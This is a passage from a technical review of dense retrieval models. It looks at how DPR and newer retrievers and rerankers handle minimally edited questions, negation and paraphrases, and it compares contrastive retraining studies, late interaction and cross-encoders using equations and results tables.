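$$L_{QQ}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,q^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,q^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\text{sim}(q,q_j^-)}}$$

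The *m* negatives are the edited question and the other questions in the batch. The dot-product loss simply penalises a high score between the original and the edited question:

$$L_{QQ}=\text{sim}(q,q^-)$$

The triplet loss requires the paraphrase to outscore the edited question by a margin α:

$$L_{QQ}=\max\left(0,\;\alpha-\text{sim}(q,q^+)+\text{sim}(q,q^-)\right)$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss between questions and passages, *L_QP*, and the new one:

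$$L=L_{QP}+\lambda L_{QQ}$$

The table compares the three forms on invented scores, with one negative and a margin of 2.

| sim(*q*, *q*⁺) | sim(*q*, *q*⁻) | InfoNCE | Dot product | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.31 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 |

InfoNCE and the triplet loss depend on how much higher the paraphrase scores than the other question. The dot-product loss ignores the paraphrase, so it is lowest in the last row, even though the gap between the two questions is no larger there than in the first. It also has no minimum, because the score can keep falling. This may be why it worked best with a small weight, a λ of 0.03, compared with 0.5 for InfoNCE.

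None of the three forms of the new loss guarantees that the edited question retrieves the right passage. In the earlier two-number example, the original question is at (3, 0), its passage is at (2, 0) and the edited question's passage is at (1, 1). Moving the edited question to either (1, 2) or (1, 0) gives it a score of 3 with the original question. At (1, 2), it scores 3 with its own passage and 2 with the original's, so it retrieves the right one. At (1, 0), those scores are 1 and 2, so it retrieves the wrong one. The new loss pushes the two questions apart, but the ordinary loss on the edited question has to determine the direction in which it moves.

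### Results on the edited questions

Zhang and colleagues also trained two versions with only the ordinary loss, to separate the effect of the new loss from that of the extra data. They added 33,000 random questions from PAQ to the training data for one version and the 33,000 edited questions to the training data for the other. The table gives the results for DPR built on BERT-base. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) comes from ranking 50 passages, and the top-1 accuracy (in percent) comes from searching all of Wikipedia.

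| Added to training | MRR, AmbigQA set | MRR, GPT set | Top-1, AmbigQA set | Top-1, GPT set | Top-1, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.563 | 0.507 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 46.6 |
| Random questions | 0.557 | 0.524 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 48.2 |
| Edited questions | 0.543 | 0.529 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 46.4 |
| Edited questions and new loss | 0.569 | 0.547 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 48.1 |

More training data alone did not solve the problem. Adding random questions made little difference on the edited sets, and adding edited questions without the new loss lowered top-1 accuracy on the AmbigQA set by more than 3 points. Errors in PAQ's generated questions are unlikely to have caused this drop, because random questions from PAQ did much less harm.

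The drop is surprising, since edited questions should help if they are in the same batch as their originals. The description of the training doesn't make clear whether they shared batches in this version.

DPR trained with the new loss beat all three alternatives on both edited sets at top 1, top 5 and top 20, and so did the version built on BERT-large. The BERT-large version's top-1 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.1% on the AmbigQA set and from 29.2% to 32.5% on the GPT set, which brought it level with the smaller model. The new loss would be unlikely to win all 12 comparisons by chance, although the comparisons are not independent.

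The reader model's exact match score using only the first retrieved passage also rose, from 17.6% to 19.5% on the GPT set and from 14.0% to 16.6% on the AmbigQA set. These gains were larger than those in top-1 accuracy, probably because the retrained DPR returned fewer passages that mention the new answer only in passing.

### How much of the gap remains

The gains are small compared with the problem. Retraining raised top-1 accuracy by 1.3 points on the GPT set (about 30 of 2,293 questions) and by 1 point on the AmbigQA set (about 10 of 1,050). For comparison, two runs of minDPR differed by 0.8 points on the standard test by chance alone.

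Accuracy on the standard test rose as well, so the gap in top-1 accuracy between it and the edited questions did not shrink. The gap went from 15.1 to 15.3 points for the GPT set and from 18.1 to 18.6 for the AmbigQA set. The top-5 gaps narrowed slightly, from 12.7 to 12.1 points for the GPT set and from 20.0 to 18.5 for the AmbigQA set.

Even these results are probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues had no development set of edited questions, and they had found that accuracy on the ordinary development questions did not predict accuracy on edited ones, so they chose the saved version of each model that ranked passages best on the edited test questions themselves. They chose the baselines the same way, but the new method also had three losses and a weight to choose from, which gave it more chances to score well by luck. For the smaller model, InfoNCE gave the best MRR on the GPT set,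 while the dot-product loss gave the best MRR on the AmbigQA set and the best retrieval results.

The choice of saved versions also weakens the claim that the new training doesn't hurt performance on ordinary questions. For the standard test, the researchers used the version that did best on the ordinary development questions, which may not be the version that produced the results on edited questions. The study shows that the new training can produce a model that does well on the standard test and a model that does slightly better on edited questions, but these may be different models.

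Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether the encoder could tell the questions apart. Using new paraphrases written by InstructGPT, they counted a success when the original question's embedding was closer to a paraphrase than to the edited question. Training with the new loss raised the success rate, most of all with InfoNCE. But the dot-product loss gave the best retrieval, so separating the questions better didn't always mean finding the right passages more often.

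### Training on sentences with reversed meanings

A study from the database company Redis, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026), found that such retraining did much more harm. The researchers fine-tuned four small dual encoders on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, then repeated the training with 23,857 additional examples, about 19% of the new total, built from pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

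The pairs cover three kinds of change. Some add or remove a negation. Others swap roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", or change which words a description applies to. The rest reverse a spatial relation, such as "above" and "below". Each additional training example uses the first sentence of a pair as both the query and the positive passage, and the second as the negative passage.

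The encoders scale all embeddings to length 1 and compare them by cosine. A sentence therefore has a score of 1, or very nearly 1, with itself. Considering only the altered sentence as a negative, the loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{(c-1)/0.1}\right)$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two sentences and 0.1 is the temperature, a setting that magnifies differences in score. At a cosine of 0.95, the loss is 0.47, and at 0.5, it is 0.007. The training therefore pushes near-identical sentences apart strongly. The additional examples never include a rewording, so they don't teach the encoder which changes to ignore.

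Ralev and colleagues tested retrieval on NanoBEIR, a smaller version of a benchmark that combines search tests from many fields. The table shows the average NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, and the change in how often the first result was relevant.

| Encoder | NDCG@10, ordinary training | With altered sentences | Change | Change in relevant first results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% | −12.0% |
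| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% | −13.0% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% | −12.4% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% | −44.2% |

The drops are far larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.006 for the first three encoders and 0.018 for the fourth.

In return, the encoders became only partly better at telling altered sentences from their originals. After ordinary training, the cosine similarity between a sentence and its version with a negation or swapped roles was almost as high as between a real question and its answer. Sentences with reversed spatial relations were nearly indistinguishable from their originals. The additional examples clearly lowered the similarity for negation and spatial relations. Swapped roles improved less, and their scores still overlapped with those of the other categories.

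### The geometric argument for a trade-off

Ralev and colleagues expected this drawback because of a theoretical result about CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no such space can represent both the content of a scene and which attribute belongs to which object.

Their argument starts with a picture of two objects. Its embedding should be close to the embeddings of both objects, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and far from those of all others. Kang and colleagues look for the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises the sum of its cosines with the two objects minus its cosines with the rest. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best choice is

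$$v=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\|x_1+x_2\|}$$

Suppose that "red" adds the same vector to the embedding of a car as to that of a ball, and that "black" does too. Then a red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball both have the embedding car + ball + red + black, up to scaling, because the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. No score calculated from that embedding can tell the two scenes apart. The paper derives similar conflicts for spatial relations and negation.

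Ralev and colleagues extend the argument from images to text under three assumptions: each text has one vector of length 1, the score is the cosine, and scoring has no access to individual words. They conclude that if texts must stay close to others on the same topic, some altered sentences can't be separated from paraphrases by a fixed margin. They state this as an informal theorem and rely on the proofs for images.

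Those proofs assume more than good retrieval requires. The condition for a picture of two objects is only that it be closer to those objects than to absent ones, and many vectors other than the exact sum satisfy it. Suppose that "dog" is at (1, 0, 0) and "man" at (0, 1, 0), and that the third number, *h* or −*h*, records who bit whom. The two sentences then have the embeddings

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-h^2}{2}},\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1-h^2}{2}},\;\pm h\right)$$

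| *h* | Cosine with "dog" and with "man" | Cosine between the two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Recording the order weakens how well the vector represents the topic, but only slightly at first. With *h* at 0.2, the sentences are already distinct and have lost only 0.02 of their closeness to each word. This example shows that a vector can record the order and still represent most of the topic. A real encoder has to record many such distinctions at once, so the loss may not be negligible in practice.

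The results in the table also fit poorly with the explanation that the embeddings are too small. GTE-ModernBERT-base's embeddings have 768 dimensions and the other three models' have 384, yet it had by far the largest drop. Unsuitable training settings for that model seem a more likely cause.

DPR is also less constrained than the theory assumes. Its embeddings can differ in length, and it only has to rank a different passage first for an altered question, rather than give every altered question a score below a fixed threshold.

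### Checking word by word

If one vector per text is the bottleneck, a system could use those vectors to find candidates and then compare the candidates' individual words with the query's. Ralev and colleagues tested five small models, which they call verifiers, for this second step. Each verifier works from a table *M* of cosine similarities between every word piece of the query and every word piece of the candidate.

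The first verifier averages the whole table. The second, MaxSim, is the score used in most late-interaction systems, which keep one vector per word piece. For each of the query's *m* word pieces, it takes the best match in the candidate, then averages the results:

$$F(q,c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j M_{ij}$$

Here is an invented table for "dog bit man" as the query and "man bit dog" as the candidate.

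| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **bit** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **man** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Every row contains a 1, so MaxSim gives a perfect score, just as it would for two identical sentences. The reversal changes only the positions of the high values, which run from the top right to the bottom left instead of from the top left to the bottom right. In a real encoder, a word's vector depends on its neighbours, so the values would be slightly below 1, but the score would still be nearly perfect.

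The formula also handles negation poorly. If the query is "the box is locked" and the candidate is "the box is not locked", every word in the query has a match in the candidate. Nothing in the query has to match "not", so that word has little effect on the result.

The third verifier favours matches at similar positions, but it also gave altered sentences high scores. The last two are a small image-recognition network and a small Transformer, the type of network on which BERT is based. They process the table as a pattern, so they can detect reversed or missing matches, and they gave the altered sentences much lower scores. The Transformer did best on spatial relations when Ralev and colleagues trained it together with the encoder.

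The test used 5,964 held-out pairs built in the same way as the training pairs and measured only the average score of altered sentences. A verifier that also gave low scores to genuine paraphrases would do just as well. Reranking NanoBEIR results provides a partial check. MaxSim was the best verifier on that task when the encoder stayed fixed, and the Transformer gave the largest gains when the encoder and verifier were trained together. A good reranker for ordinary searches can therefore still fail to detect a reversed meaning.

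### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Zhang and colleagues report no loss on ordinary questions, while Ralev and colleagues report a substantial one, but they tested on different data. Zhang and colleagues tested DPR on Natural Questions, the data set it was trained on. Ralev and colleagues also trained on Natural Questions but reported only the average over NanoBEIR. DPR's new training could therefore have reduced its accuracy in other fields without the test detecting it, and the Redis encoders may have lost little on ordinary questions from Natural Questions.

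The added examples differ even more. Each of DPR's edited questions came with its own passage, so the encoder could learn what to move the question toward as well as what to move it away from. The altered sentences had no passage of their own, and their only positive was the original sentence. Training on them also involved comparing sentences with each other, while retrieval compares questions with passages. The amount of added data is an unlikely explanation, since Zhang and colleagues added 33,000 edited questions to 58,880 ordinary ones, a larger share than the 19% in the Redis study.

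Training time also differed. DPR trained for 40 epochs, while the Redis encoders typically trained for about four minutes per version. Ralev and colleagues held the time fixed for each encoder, so the version with altered sentences probably saw about a fifth fewer ordinary examples. That alone is unlikely to explain the losses, because all four encoders were already general-purpose models. But a short run might end before an encoder has adjusted to the new examples and recovered its general accuracy. The results also don't include the encoders' scores from before fine-tuning, which would show how much each version gained or lost overall.

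### Other attempts to train on contrasts

Training on a narrow set of questions can damage DPR itself, but work on questions about dates shows that some of the damage is avoidable. In *Temporal Information Retrieval via Time-Specifier Model Merging*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) retrained DPR on TimeQA, whose questions ask about facts that change over time, such as which position a politician held from 1997 to 2001. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages among the first 20 results. The Natural Questions figures come from a different version of the test and aren't comparable with those above.

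| Version of DPR | TimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.1 | 76.6 |
| All weights retrained | 66.2 | 30.7 |
| Small added matrices trained (LoRA) | 78.4 | 63.0 |
| Seven retrained copies averaged | 79.2 | 66.0 |

LoRA leaves most of the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. For the last version, Han and colleagues trained a separate copy of DPR for each of seven kinds of time expression, such as "in", "after" and "between", and averaged the copies' weights. This version changed the weights least overall. Both methods did better than full retraining on TimeQA and on Natural Questions. This suggests that sensitivity to dates doesn't necessarily come at the expense of ordinary retrieval, since the version that was best on dates didn't lose the most.

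Even the averaged version still lost more than 10 points on Natural Questions. None of the training for dates included ordinary questions from that dataset, and adding them might have reduced the loss. *TEMPS* (2026) avoids retraining by representing dates separately and adding this information to an existing retriever.

Studies of negation show that results depend heavily on which saved model is used. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. DPR scored 6.5%. Random ranking would score 25%, while a retriever that ignores the negation would score 0% because it puts the same document first for both queries.

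Fine-tuning on 948 such pairs raised another dual encoder's accuracy on negation from 11.1% to 50.1%. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the saved version with the best accuracy on negation, its MRR on MS MARCO, the set of Bing queries, was only 0.06. The version with the best average on both tests had an MRR of 0.20 and was only slightly less accurate on negation, at 48.9%. Zhang and colleagues chose versions by their results on edited questions alone, so their models could have a similar hidden weakness on ordinary questions.

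Training on these pairs also did not help the encoder with queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", and training on exclusions did not help with the pairs. Training on both kinds of data helped with both. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) likewise got its best results on negation by mixing generated examples with the existing pairs. An encoder that learns to separate "music" from "lyrics" may therefore need more examples to separate "start" from "stop".

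A separate problem is how far training should push a near-miss away. *SetBERT* (2024) reports that the triplet loss made retrieval worse for queries with logical conditions, such as "Trees not found in the Amazon". The paper argues that this loss treats a query and its negation as entirely unrelated, although both are about trees. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, edit documents instead of questions. They train the model to score a document missing its key passage below the complete document but above unrelated ones. The training of the Redis encoders set no such lower limit on the score of a near-miss.

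*LogiCoL* (2025) groups queries into training batches by their logical structure and uses relations between them, for example that one query's results must exclude another's. This puts related queries in the same batch, which rarely happens with DPR's random batches.

The best evidence that the trade-off is avoidable comes from *Promptriever* (Weller, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024). They trained a dual encoder with 7 billion parameters to follow instructions that narrow a search, for instance to films that James Cameron made before 2022 without a co-director. A language model wrote an instruction for each of about 490,000 MS MARCO queries. Another model wrote passages that fit the query but violated the instruction, and these served as negatives. Other generated passages satisfied both the query and the instruction.

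The model became much better at following instructions. It scored 11.2 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means that instructions have no effect, while a similar model without this training scored −3.1. Ordinary retrieval barely changed. The average score on BEIR, the full version of NanoBEIR, was 55.0 with the new training and 54.9 without it.

This model is far larger than DPR and was trained for a broader skill than noticing a changed word. Its sensitivity to instructions did not make it reliably sensitive to small edits. In the negation test of van den Elsen and colleagues, two versions of it scored 18.1% and 19.7%, while the similar model without instructions scored 13.0%. All three scores were below random ranking.

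Semantic caching compares each new question with earlier ones and reuses a language model's stored answer when two questions are similar enough, so confusing "start" with "stop" gives the user a wrong answer. *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025) trains an encoder to place duplicate questions together and different ones apart, and reports large gains in recognising duplicates.

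Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, trained a small encoder on 8 million pairs. On a standard measure of how well scores separate matching from non-matching pairs, where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.833, compared with 0.660 for the best general-purpose encoder. The lead was smaller on a measure of how often the cache's chosen answers would be right, with scores of 0.445 and 0.380 out of a possible 0.809. These tests show that encoders can learn to compare questions, but they don't measure the effect on retrieval because they involve no search for passages.

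### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

A decisive test would compare versions of the same DPR model trained with the ordinary data, with random extra questions, with edited questions and their passages, with the question-to-question loss added, and with altered sentences in the style of Ralev and colleagues. Every version should train on the same number of ordinary examples, and for long enough that its accuracy levels off. Several runs of each would show which differences exceed chance.

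The researchers would use separate development sets of ordinary and edited questions to choose one saved version of each model, then test it on Natural Questions, new edited questions and data sets from other fields. Some of the edited questions should be based on questions outside the training set, which would also show whether large margins on familiar questions cause part of the problem.

If every version that improves on edited questions loses accuracy in other fields, even when trained with gentler methods such as LoRA, the cause is probably the use of one vector per text. If only the version trained with altered sentences loses accuracy, the problem is how Ralev and colleagues built their examples. Repeating the test with larger encoders would show whether the instruction-following model's small loss of accuracy comes from its size or its training data.

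## Whether newer retrievers and rerankers do better

Retraining DPR did not fix most of its errors on edited questions. Two other approaches have produced models that handle small changes in meaning much better than DPR, although some kinds of edit still cause frequent errors. Cross-encoders and late-interaction models compare the question and the passage word by word. Other retrievers keep one vector per text but replace BERT with a larger language model trained on more varied data.

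### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder processes the question and the passage as one text. With BERT, the input consists of the start marker, the question, a separator and the passage. Each layer of the network updates the vector of every word piece using the vectors of all the others, including those on the far side of the separator. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of the update that word piece *i* takes from word piece *j* is

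$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{u_i^{\top}k_j}}{\sum_{l}e^{u_i^{\top}k_l}}$$

where the layer computes *uᵢ* and *kⱼ* from the current vectors of the two word pieces. After the last layer, the network turns the start marker's vector into a single number, which is the passage's score.

Suppose a passage on the national anthem contains both "poem" and "tune". For the word "lyrics" in the question, the product *uᵢ*ᵀ*kⱼ* might be 3 with "poem" and 1 with "tune". Counting only these two words, "lyrics" gets 88% of its update from "poem" and 12% from "tune". If replacing "lyrics" with "music" changes the products to 1 and 3, the shares are reversed. The new word then gets most of its update from a different part of the passage, and later layers can combine it with the name that appears there. DPR has no such step, because its passage embedding is the same for both questions.

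This design makes the comparison possible, but the network still has to learn to make it. The reader that Zhang and colleagues used also processes the question together with each passage, yet it did worse on edited questions than on ordinary ones.

A cross-encoder can't process passages before the question arrives. At DPR's embedding speed, scoring 100 passages would take about 0.15 seconds, but scoring all 21 million would take hours. In practice, a faster retriever picks the candidates and the cross-encoder reorders them, which is why people call it a reranker.

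### Late interaction

Late interaction is a compromise between the two designs. ColBERT, the best-known example, embeds the question and the passage separately, as DPR does, but keeps a vector for every word piece. It scores a passage with the MaxSim method described earlier, except that it adds up the best matches for the question's word pieces instead of averaging them.

The table uses invented numbers to show the best similarity for each main word of the two anthem questions. One passage says that Key "wrote" a "poem", and the other says that Smith "composed" a "tune".

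| Question word | Best match in the Key passage | Best match in the Smith passage |
|---|---|---|
| wrote | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| anthem | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| lyrics | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| music | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For the lyrics question, the passage on Key scores 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 and the passage on Smith scores 2.2. For the music question, they score 2.5 and 2.6, so the right passage ranks first both times. The changed word has its own term in the sum, as it does in BM25, so the encoder can't lose it by compressing the whole question into one vector. But the other words can still outweigh it. If "music" matched "tune" at only 0.7, the passage on Key would score 0.1 higher on the music question.

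Late interaction works best when the edit adds or replaces a word in the question. Deleting the "2" from a question about *Pet Sematary 2* removes a term from the MaxSim sum, but nothing in the shorter question lowers the score of a passage about the sequel. MaxSim has the same problem with reversed word order and with a "not" that appears only in the passage.

Unlike a cross-encoder, ColBERT can embed the passages in advance. But it stores more than 100 vectors for a 100-word passage instead of one, so its successor, ColBERTv2, compresses the vectors.

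### What a reranker cannot recover

If the retriever doesn't return a passage with the answer, no reranker can put one first. When a reranker reorders the first *k* passages, its top-1 accuracy is

$$\text{top-1 after reranking}=R_k\times c$$

where *R_k* is the retriever's top-k accuracy and *c* is the share of the remaining questions for which the reranker puts an answer-bearing passage first. Since *c* can't exceed 1, the results that Zhang and colleagues reported for DPR give the upper limits below, in percent.

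| | Standard test | AmbigQA set | GPT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR's top-1 accuracy | 46.6 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| Limit after reranking 5 passages | 70.0 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| Limit after reranking 20 passages | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 |

A reranker could therefore more than double DPR's top-1 accuracy on both edited sets. To match DPR's ordinary 46.6% on the GPT set, it would have to rank a correct passage first for 64% of the questions that have an answer in the first 20 passages. That potential gain is much larger than the 1.3 points from retraining. The other 27% of questions in the GPT set have no answer in those 20 passages, so they would still require a better retriever or a longer list of candidates. Reranking is least useful for rare names. DPR found an answer in its first 20 passages for only 25.4% of the birthplace questions, so even a perfect reranker would miss about three out of four.

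Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in fact-checking. In *When Claims Evolve*, they edited social media claims so that the same fact-check still applied, then searched for that fact-check with an embedding model followed by a reranker. A strong reranker reduced the losses caused by the edits but couldn't fully make up for what the first search had missed.

### Two documents that differ by a negation

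The clearest comparison of these designs comes from the negation test described in the previous section. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) started with 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that are almost the same except for a negation. In one paragraph of an example pair, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", and in the other it replaced nickel there too. Crowd workers then wrote, for each paragraph, a question that the other couldn't answer. For this pair, they asked which countries replaced nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century and which did not.

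A dual encoder with question embeddings *q*₁ and *q*₂ and paragraph embeddings *d*₁ and *d*₂ gets credit for a pair only if

$$q_1^{\top}(d_1-d_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2^{\top}(d_1-d_2)<0$$

If the two question embeddings are almost the same, the two products usually have the same sign, which is why so many models score below the 25% expected from random ranking. People find the task easy; three annotators ranked everything correctly in a sample of ten pairs.

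Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and added newer models. They also tried language models that receive the question and both paragraphs in a prompt and rank the two paragraphs in their written output. The table shows each design's range of scores in percent.

| Design | Models tested in 2023 | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25) | 2.0 | – |
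| Learned keyword weights (SPLADE) | 8.0–8.7 | 9.9 |
| Dual encoders | 6.8–11.1 | 6.8–39.0 |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 13.0–19.7 | – |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4–50.6 | 31.6–65.2 |
| Language models that order a list | – | 11.4–77.3 |

DPR scored 6.8%, the lowest of the dual encoders in the 2023 study. The result for keyword search is weak evidence about negation, because the crowd workers weren't allowed to use any word that occurred in only one of the two paragraphs.

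The designs' ranking fits the account above. Late interaction beats the 2023 dual encoders, and cross-encoders beat both. Weller and colleagues looked at individual examples from the first version of ColBERT and found that MaxSim never selected a negation word in the paragraph as the best match for anything in the question. Fine-tuning on negation corrected this, but ColBERT took nearly 20 passes through the data to learn what a dual encoder learned in fewer than three.

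Some dual encoders respond to the change in the question, but in the wrong direction. On pairs of questions that differ by a negation, one dual encoder from RocketQA ranked the paragraphs in the wrong order for both questions in about 20% of pairs, more than twice as often as it ranked them correctly for both. So for negation at least, moving the embeddings of two questions further apart isn't enough to rank the right paragraph first for each.

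Model size helps but doesn't determine accuracy. In the MonoT5 family of cross-encoders, accuracy rose from 27.7% with 61 million parameters to 50.6% with 2.85 billion. But the best cross-encoder in the 2025 study, a multilingual reranker from Jina AI, reached 65.2% with only 278 million parameters, while another with 7 billion reached 31.6%. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the Jina model's training data contained more or better examples of negation.

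The dual encoders show the same pattern. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6% and a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 19.0%, both below random ranking. GritLM, which is about the same size as the Alibaba model, also represents each text as one vector, but it scored 39.0%, above random ranking and several cross-encoders. It was trained both to embed text and to generate it, which may have helped, though the study doesn't isolate the cause.

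Among language models that order a list, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.1%, or 76.9% with five worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 77.3% without examples. Their errors were often on harder pairs, such as one that depends on whether an invitation to a "formal" or "informal" exhibition counts as official. These models are by far the most expensive option per passage. They date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

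Training on negation raised the scores of all four designs that the 2025 study retrained. MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder, rose from 34.9% to 71.6%, while the dual encoder and ColBERT reached only about 50%. Choosing the saved version of MonoT5-base by its results on both ordinary search and negation raised its MRR on MS MARCO from 0.16 to 0.30 without lowering its negation score. Its gains also carried over to queries that exclude something, unlike those of the other three designs.

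NevIR is stricter than the test of minimally edited questions in one respect, because its two paragraphs are nearly identical, while the passages on Key and Smith differ in many ways that could help a retriever. NevIR also tests negation, which the minimally edited questions largely leave out because Zhang and colleagues rejected edits whose only new word was "not". But each model only has to order two paragraphs, so NevIR doesn't show whether the model could find either of them among millions.

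### Small edits to sentences

Three other studies cover a wider range of edits. They compare sentences, captions or unfinished statements instead of matching questions to passages, so they test the encoders but not a complete search.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, used rules to edit sentences. A program converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one element, and generates a new sentence from the result. For example, swapping two nodes turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". A second model then checks that the new sentence contradicts the old one. Human annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of a sample.

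Each test item contains an original sentence *s*, a paraphrase *p* and an edited sentence *f*. An embedding model succeeds if

$$\text{sim}(s,p)>\text{sim}(s,f)$$

The model has to treat the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the edited sentence is, even though the edit changes the meaning only slightly and usually keeps more of the original's words.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, used the same kinds of edit but replaced the paraphrase with a translation. The model has to place a foreign-language sentence *t* closer to the English original *e* than to the edited English version *e′*:

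$$\text{sim}(t,e)>\text{sim}(t,e')$$

Here the two candidates are almost identical, and neither shares much wording with the translation. This is closer to DPR's task, in which two nearly identical questions compete for the same passage. The table gives the average error rate for each kind of edit, across 29 embedding models for *Sentence Smith* and 17 models for *ALEE*. The *ALEE* figures are for its 200-language set, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

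| Edit | Example | *Sentence Smith* | *ALEE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | good → bad | 31% | 20% |
| Negation | believes → doesn't believe | 29% | 16% |
| Swapped roles | snake bites tiger → tiger bites snake | 21% | 21% |
| Detail left out | bites a snake → bites | 10% | – |
| More general word | penguin → bird | 9% | 21% |

The two studies disagree about which edits are hardest. Negation is among the hardest in *Sentence Smith* and the easiest in *ALEE*, while replacing a word with a more general one shows the reverse. The difference on negation may come from the task. Adding "not" barely changes the wording, which gives the edited sentence a strong advantage over a paraphrase, but no such advantage when the comparison is with a translation. The difference on more general words may come from the filters. Li and colleagues kept only edits that clearly contradict the original, which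 probably removed subtle changes such as "penguin" to "bird", while Michail and colleagues kept many that don't. In both studies, opposites and swapped roles cause errors at least a fifth of the time.

Newer and larger models don't always do better on these edits. In *ALEE*, accuracy averaged over its three data sets rose with size in Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding family, from 69.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 80.1% with 8 billion. But LaBSE, a much smaller and older model, reached 87.9%. It was trained to match translations, so the task suits it. In *Sentence Smith*, which involves no translation, LaBSE ranked only 16th of 29.

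Longer texts make edits harder to detect. On one of *ALEE*'s data sets, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence in the paragraph had changed. This matters for DPR because the words that answer a question may be a small part of a 100-word passage.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) tested changes of name separately from other changes. The name test uses unfinished statements such as "Justin Fleming was originally from". A model passes if its embeddings of this statement and a paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its embedding of the same statement about Andrew Durante. Random vectors would pass a third of the time. Two large embedding models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding and the 12-billion-parameter KaLM-Embedding, almost always passed.

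The models did much worse on 4,752 image captions with subtler edits. They handled changes to a caption's main object best, but often failed when only an attribute changed, as from "open" to "closed" pizza boxes, or a relation, as from a motorcycle "inside" a building to one "outside" it. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training rewards encoders for using the easiest clue available, which is often a name.

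The near-perfect result on names doesn't mean that retrieval of rare names is solved. Telling Fleming from Durante only requires their embeddings to differ, but a search has to match an obscure name to the right passage among millions. NV-Embed, a 2024 model of similar size, was still slightly behind BM25 on the rarest names in EntityQuestions.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

A retriever that reacted strongly to every changed word would do well on many of these edits but badly in ordinary use, where different wordings often mean the same thing. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) altered real queries from four data sets, including Natural Questions and MS MARCO, in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and measured how much ranking quality (NDCG@10) fell. Of the eight dense retrievers tested, six use large language models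 and two, Contriever and BGE-M3, use BERT-type encoders.

Typing errors hurt the best of the newer models much less. On MS MARCO, misspelling one word lowered Contriever's score by about 42% and BGE-M3's by 17%. The scores of three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) fell by 6% to 12%. Two retrievers trained for queries that require reasoning lost about 27%, so building a retriever on a large language model doesn't guarantee robustness.

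Replacing a word with a synonym lowered scores for all of them, by 22% to 27% on MS MARCO. Paraphrasing the whole query lowered scores by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA, probably because HotpotQA queries are longer (17.6 words on average, compared with 6), so each word matters less.

These figures overstate the weakness, because some of the automatic changes damage the query. One changed "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", and another swapped two words to produce "who back the doc in plays to the future". Still, the retrievers lose a good deal of accuracy when a query is reworded without changing its meaning, whereas the embedding models in the previous tests often miss changes in meaning. Making models more sensitive to individual words would help them detect changes in meaning, but could make them less accurate on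 reworded queries.

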